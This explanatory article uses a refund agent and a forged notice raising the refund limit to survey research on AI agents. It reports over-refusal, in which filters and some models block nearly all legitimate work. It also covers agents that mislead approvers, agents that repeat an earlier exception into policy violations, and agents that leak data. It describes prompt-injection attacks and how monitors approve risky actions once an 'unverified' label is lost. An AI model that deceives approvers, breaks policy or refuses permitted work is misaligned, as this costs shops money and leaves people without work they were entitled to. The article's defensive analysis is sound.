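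The filter and the fixed plan block nearly every attack, but they also block nearly all the agent's work. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent sees any outside text, so the agent can't act on a login page it finds later. Training gave the best balance between blocking attacks and getting work done, but an attack success rate of 9 percent is far too high for an agent that pays out money.

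Li and colleagues focused on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones against the standard attack used in the study. The attack rates are therefore a poor guide to today's agents, but the damage a filter does to useful work depends less on the model. Completion rates also reflect general ability as well as obedience, since an agent can follow the login instruction and fail later for another reason.

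The test also doesn't measure whether agents ask for confirmation when they should, which matters for refunds. The agents often stopped to ask the user, which lowered their scores, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. Asking would have been the right response before a doubtful payment of $400.

Guo and colleagues measured both errors when they trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions. Its average resistance rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent over 16 tests, and from 63.8 to 88.2 percent against human attackers. They also gave it requests that looked forbidden but that the higher-ranked instruction allowed, such as revealing a PIN that isn't secret. Its score rose from 79 to 100 percent on one set of these requests and fell from 91 to 90 percent on another, so the model did not become safer simply by refusing more. But the permission in these tests always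 came from the higher-ranked source, which makes it easier to judge than a notice in a shared file.

Santos-Grueiro's results for newer models are less encouraging. In a separate experiment, each model received a pending action and the result of a validity check, and had to either carry out the action or abort it.

| Model | Invalid actions carried out | Valid actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
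| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in the first column, but it also aborted every valid action. It called for another check first, which the experiment didn't allow, so it might do better in a real shop. The experiment still shows why an assessor needs paired tests for software as well as for cars. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends counting the legitimate tasks that a defence blocks, and separating attacks that only leak information from those that do irreversible damage.

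An assessor should also record why an agent failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes a model that misses an instruction, one that ranks it wrongly, and one that reasons correctly and then acts wrongly. A refund agent that never opened the register needs a different fix from one that read $100 there and paid $400.

### Pay, hold or refuse

Unlike a car on a freeway, the refund agent can wait where it is. Suppose a day's delay costs the shop $5 in goodwill and a wrong payment costs $400. Using the same cost threshold as for cars, the agent should pay at once only if it is more than 98.8 percent sure that the new limit is genuine. Otherwise it should hold the payment, tell the customer that a person will review it, and check the new limit.

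Waiting does little harm when it affects one customer, but the harm grows with the number of customers. If 20 such requests arrive every hour, 1,080 will be waiting by midnight on Sunday. The agent should therefore have the notice checked once and apply the answer to all of them, as Waymo did with the power cut in San Francisco.

An agent that confirms the new limit at 6:00 can still make an unauthorised payment at 6:10 if the manager withdraws the limit at 6:05. To prevent this, the payment service itself has to check the limit at the moment it pays. Santos-Grueiro built services that work this way. By design, they blocked every unauthorised change, but the agents still had to find another way to finish the task. In 42 of each model's runs on these services, the agent could still finish properly, for example by working from the updated version of a record that had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did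 so in 30 of those runs and Sonnet in 16.

How well a check outside the model works depends on its settings. *APort Vault* (2026) tests such a system for payments in a simulated bank and limits its result to systems that are configured correctly.

Once the new limit is confirmed, the agent has to apply the exception only to the cases it covers. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are bad at this. In one of the paper's three kinds of task, a refund above the limit needs a manager's approval. The agent first correctly pays a large refund that has approval. A few items later, it receives a similar refund request without approval. For comparison, the researchers replaced the first large refund with an ordinary one.

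All 13 models broke the rule more often after the correct exception. Across all three kinds of task, the share of runs with violations rose from 5.5 to 53 percent for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and from 0.5 to 23 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 0 to 1.1 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. These models are small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

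The models seem to copy their own earlier decisions. When the researchers edited the record to show that the agent had skipped the first item, it became more likely to skip the second. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model they tested. The shop could likewise attach "approval required" or "covered by weekend limit" to each request. This would also help on Monday morning, when the limit is $100 again but the agent's history contains a weekend of $400 refunds.

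### Ask the manager

Holding a payment is useful only if the agent can reach somebody. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent whose policy required it to email its supervisor but gave no address. It drafted the message anyway, and its reply to the customer included internal notes about their past refunds. The refund agent in the example needs a named manager, a deputy for weekends, and a rule for what to do if neither replies. Keeping the old limit is a sensible default.

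The manager should see the payment details taken directly from the pending transaction. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), all 15 language models acting as approvers accepted an action when an agent described it misleadingly but rejected it when they saw its real details.

Doubt about a claim can also get lost before the claim reaches the person or program that decides. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave safety monitors risky actions, each with a claim that somebody had authorised it. Removing the label "unverified" from the claim raised Qwen2.5-14B's approval rate from 9 to 98 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 5 to 60 percent. Some other monitors approved nearly everything even with the label.

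The label can be lost by accident. When Hu had five models condense such claims into short notes, the models lost the label's meaning in 36 to 90 percent of cases. For example, the refund agent might write on Friday that the limit is $500 according to an unverified line in a document. If that note is then condensed, the agent might read on Saturday only that the limit is $500.

Telling the monitors to distrust unverified claims did not reliably fix this, because some ignored the instruction and others began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status in a separate field that stays attached to the claim. For the refund limit, the record could hold the amount, the source, the time of the last check and the expiry date, and the payment service could refuse any limit with no recorded check.

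### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

Road agencies publish standards for cones, colours and tapers, so an agent can learn them and become suspicious when a sign is missing. Companies have no common format for announcing that a refund limit has changed. The notice could be a line in a document, a chat message or an altered field in a database, so an agent can't check it for missing parts in the same way.

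A written notice is also much easier to fake than a lane closure. A convincing taper takes a dozen cones and an arrow board, while anyone who can edit the document can copy a manager's style in a minute. An agent should therefore give very little weight to how a notice looks. But it can check the sender far better than a car can check a flagger's credentials. The refund agent can look up which account added the line, read the register, or message the manager at a known address.

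The greatest difference is how far one error can spread. Suppose the line is forged and 20 customers an hour each wrongly get $400. The shop loses $8,000 an hour, or $432,000 by midnight on Sunday, and there is no crash or traffic jam to alert anyone. A cap on the total that agents may pay under a temporary rule would limit the damage. A $5,000 cap would stop the payments after about 38 minutes. A software designer can build in such a cap from the start, which a road agency can't do for a closure.

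The order of the steps carries over well, because a refund agent also has to notice a change, establish who made it and whether it still applies, compare the harm the possible errors would do, and know whom to ask. But a shop would have to estimate the strength of each cue from its own past notices that turned out to be genuine or false, because a likelihood ratio for a taper doesn't apply to a line in a document.

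Response and escalation also need new evidence, because the published tests mostly use simulated companies and seldom let an agent hold an action, ask a person and wait for the reply. A shop could fill part of this gap by running the agent for a month with payments switched off and planting genuine and false notices in the shop's documents. It would then record what the agent would have paid, what it would have held, and how many questions the managers had to answer.
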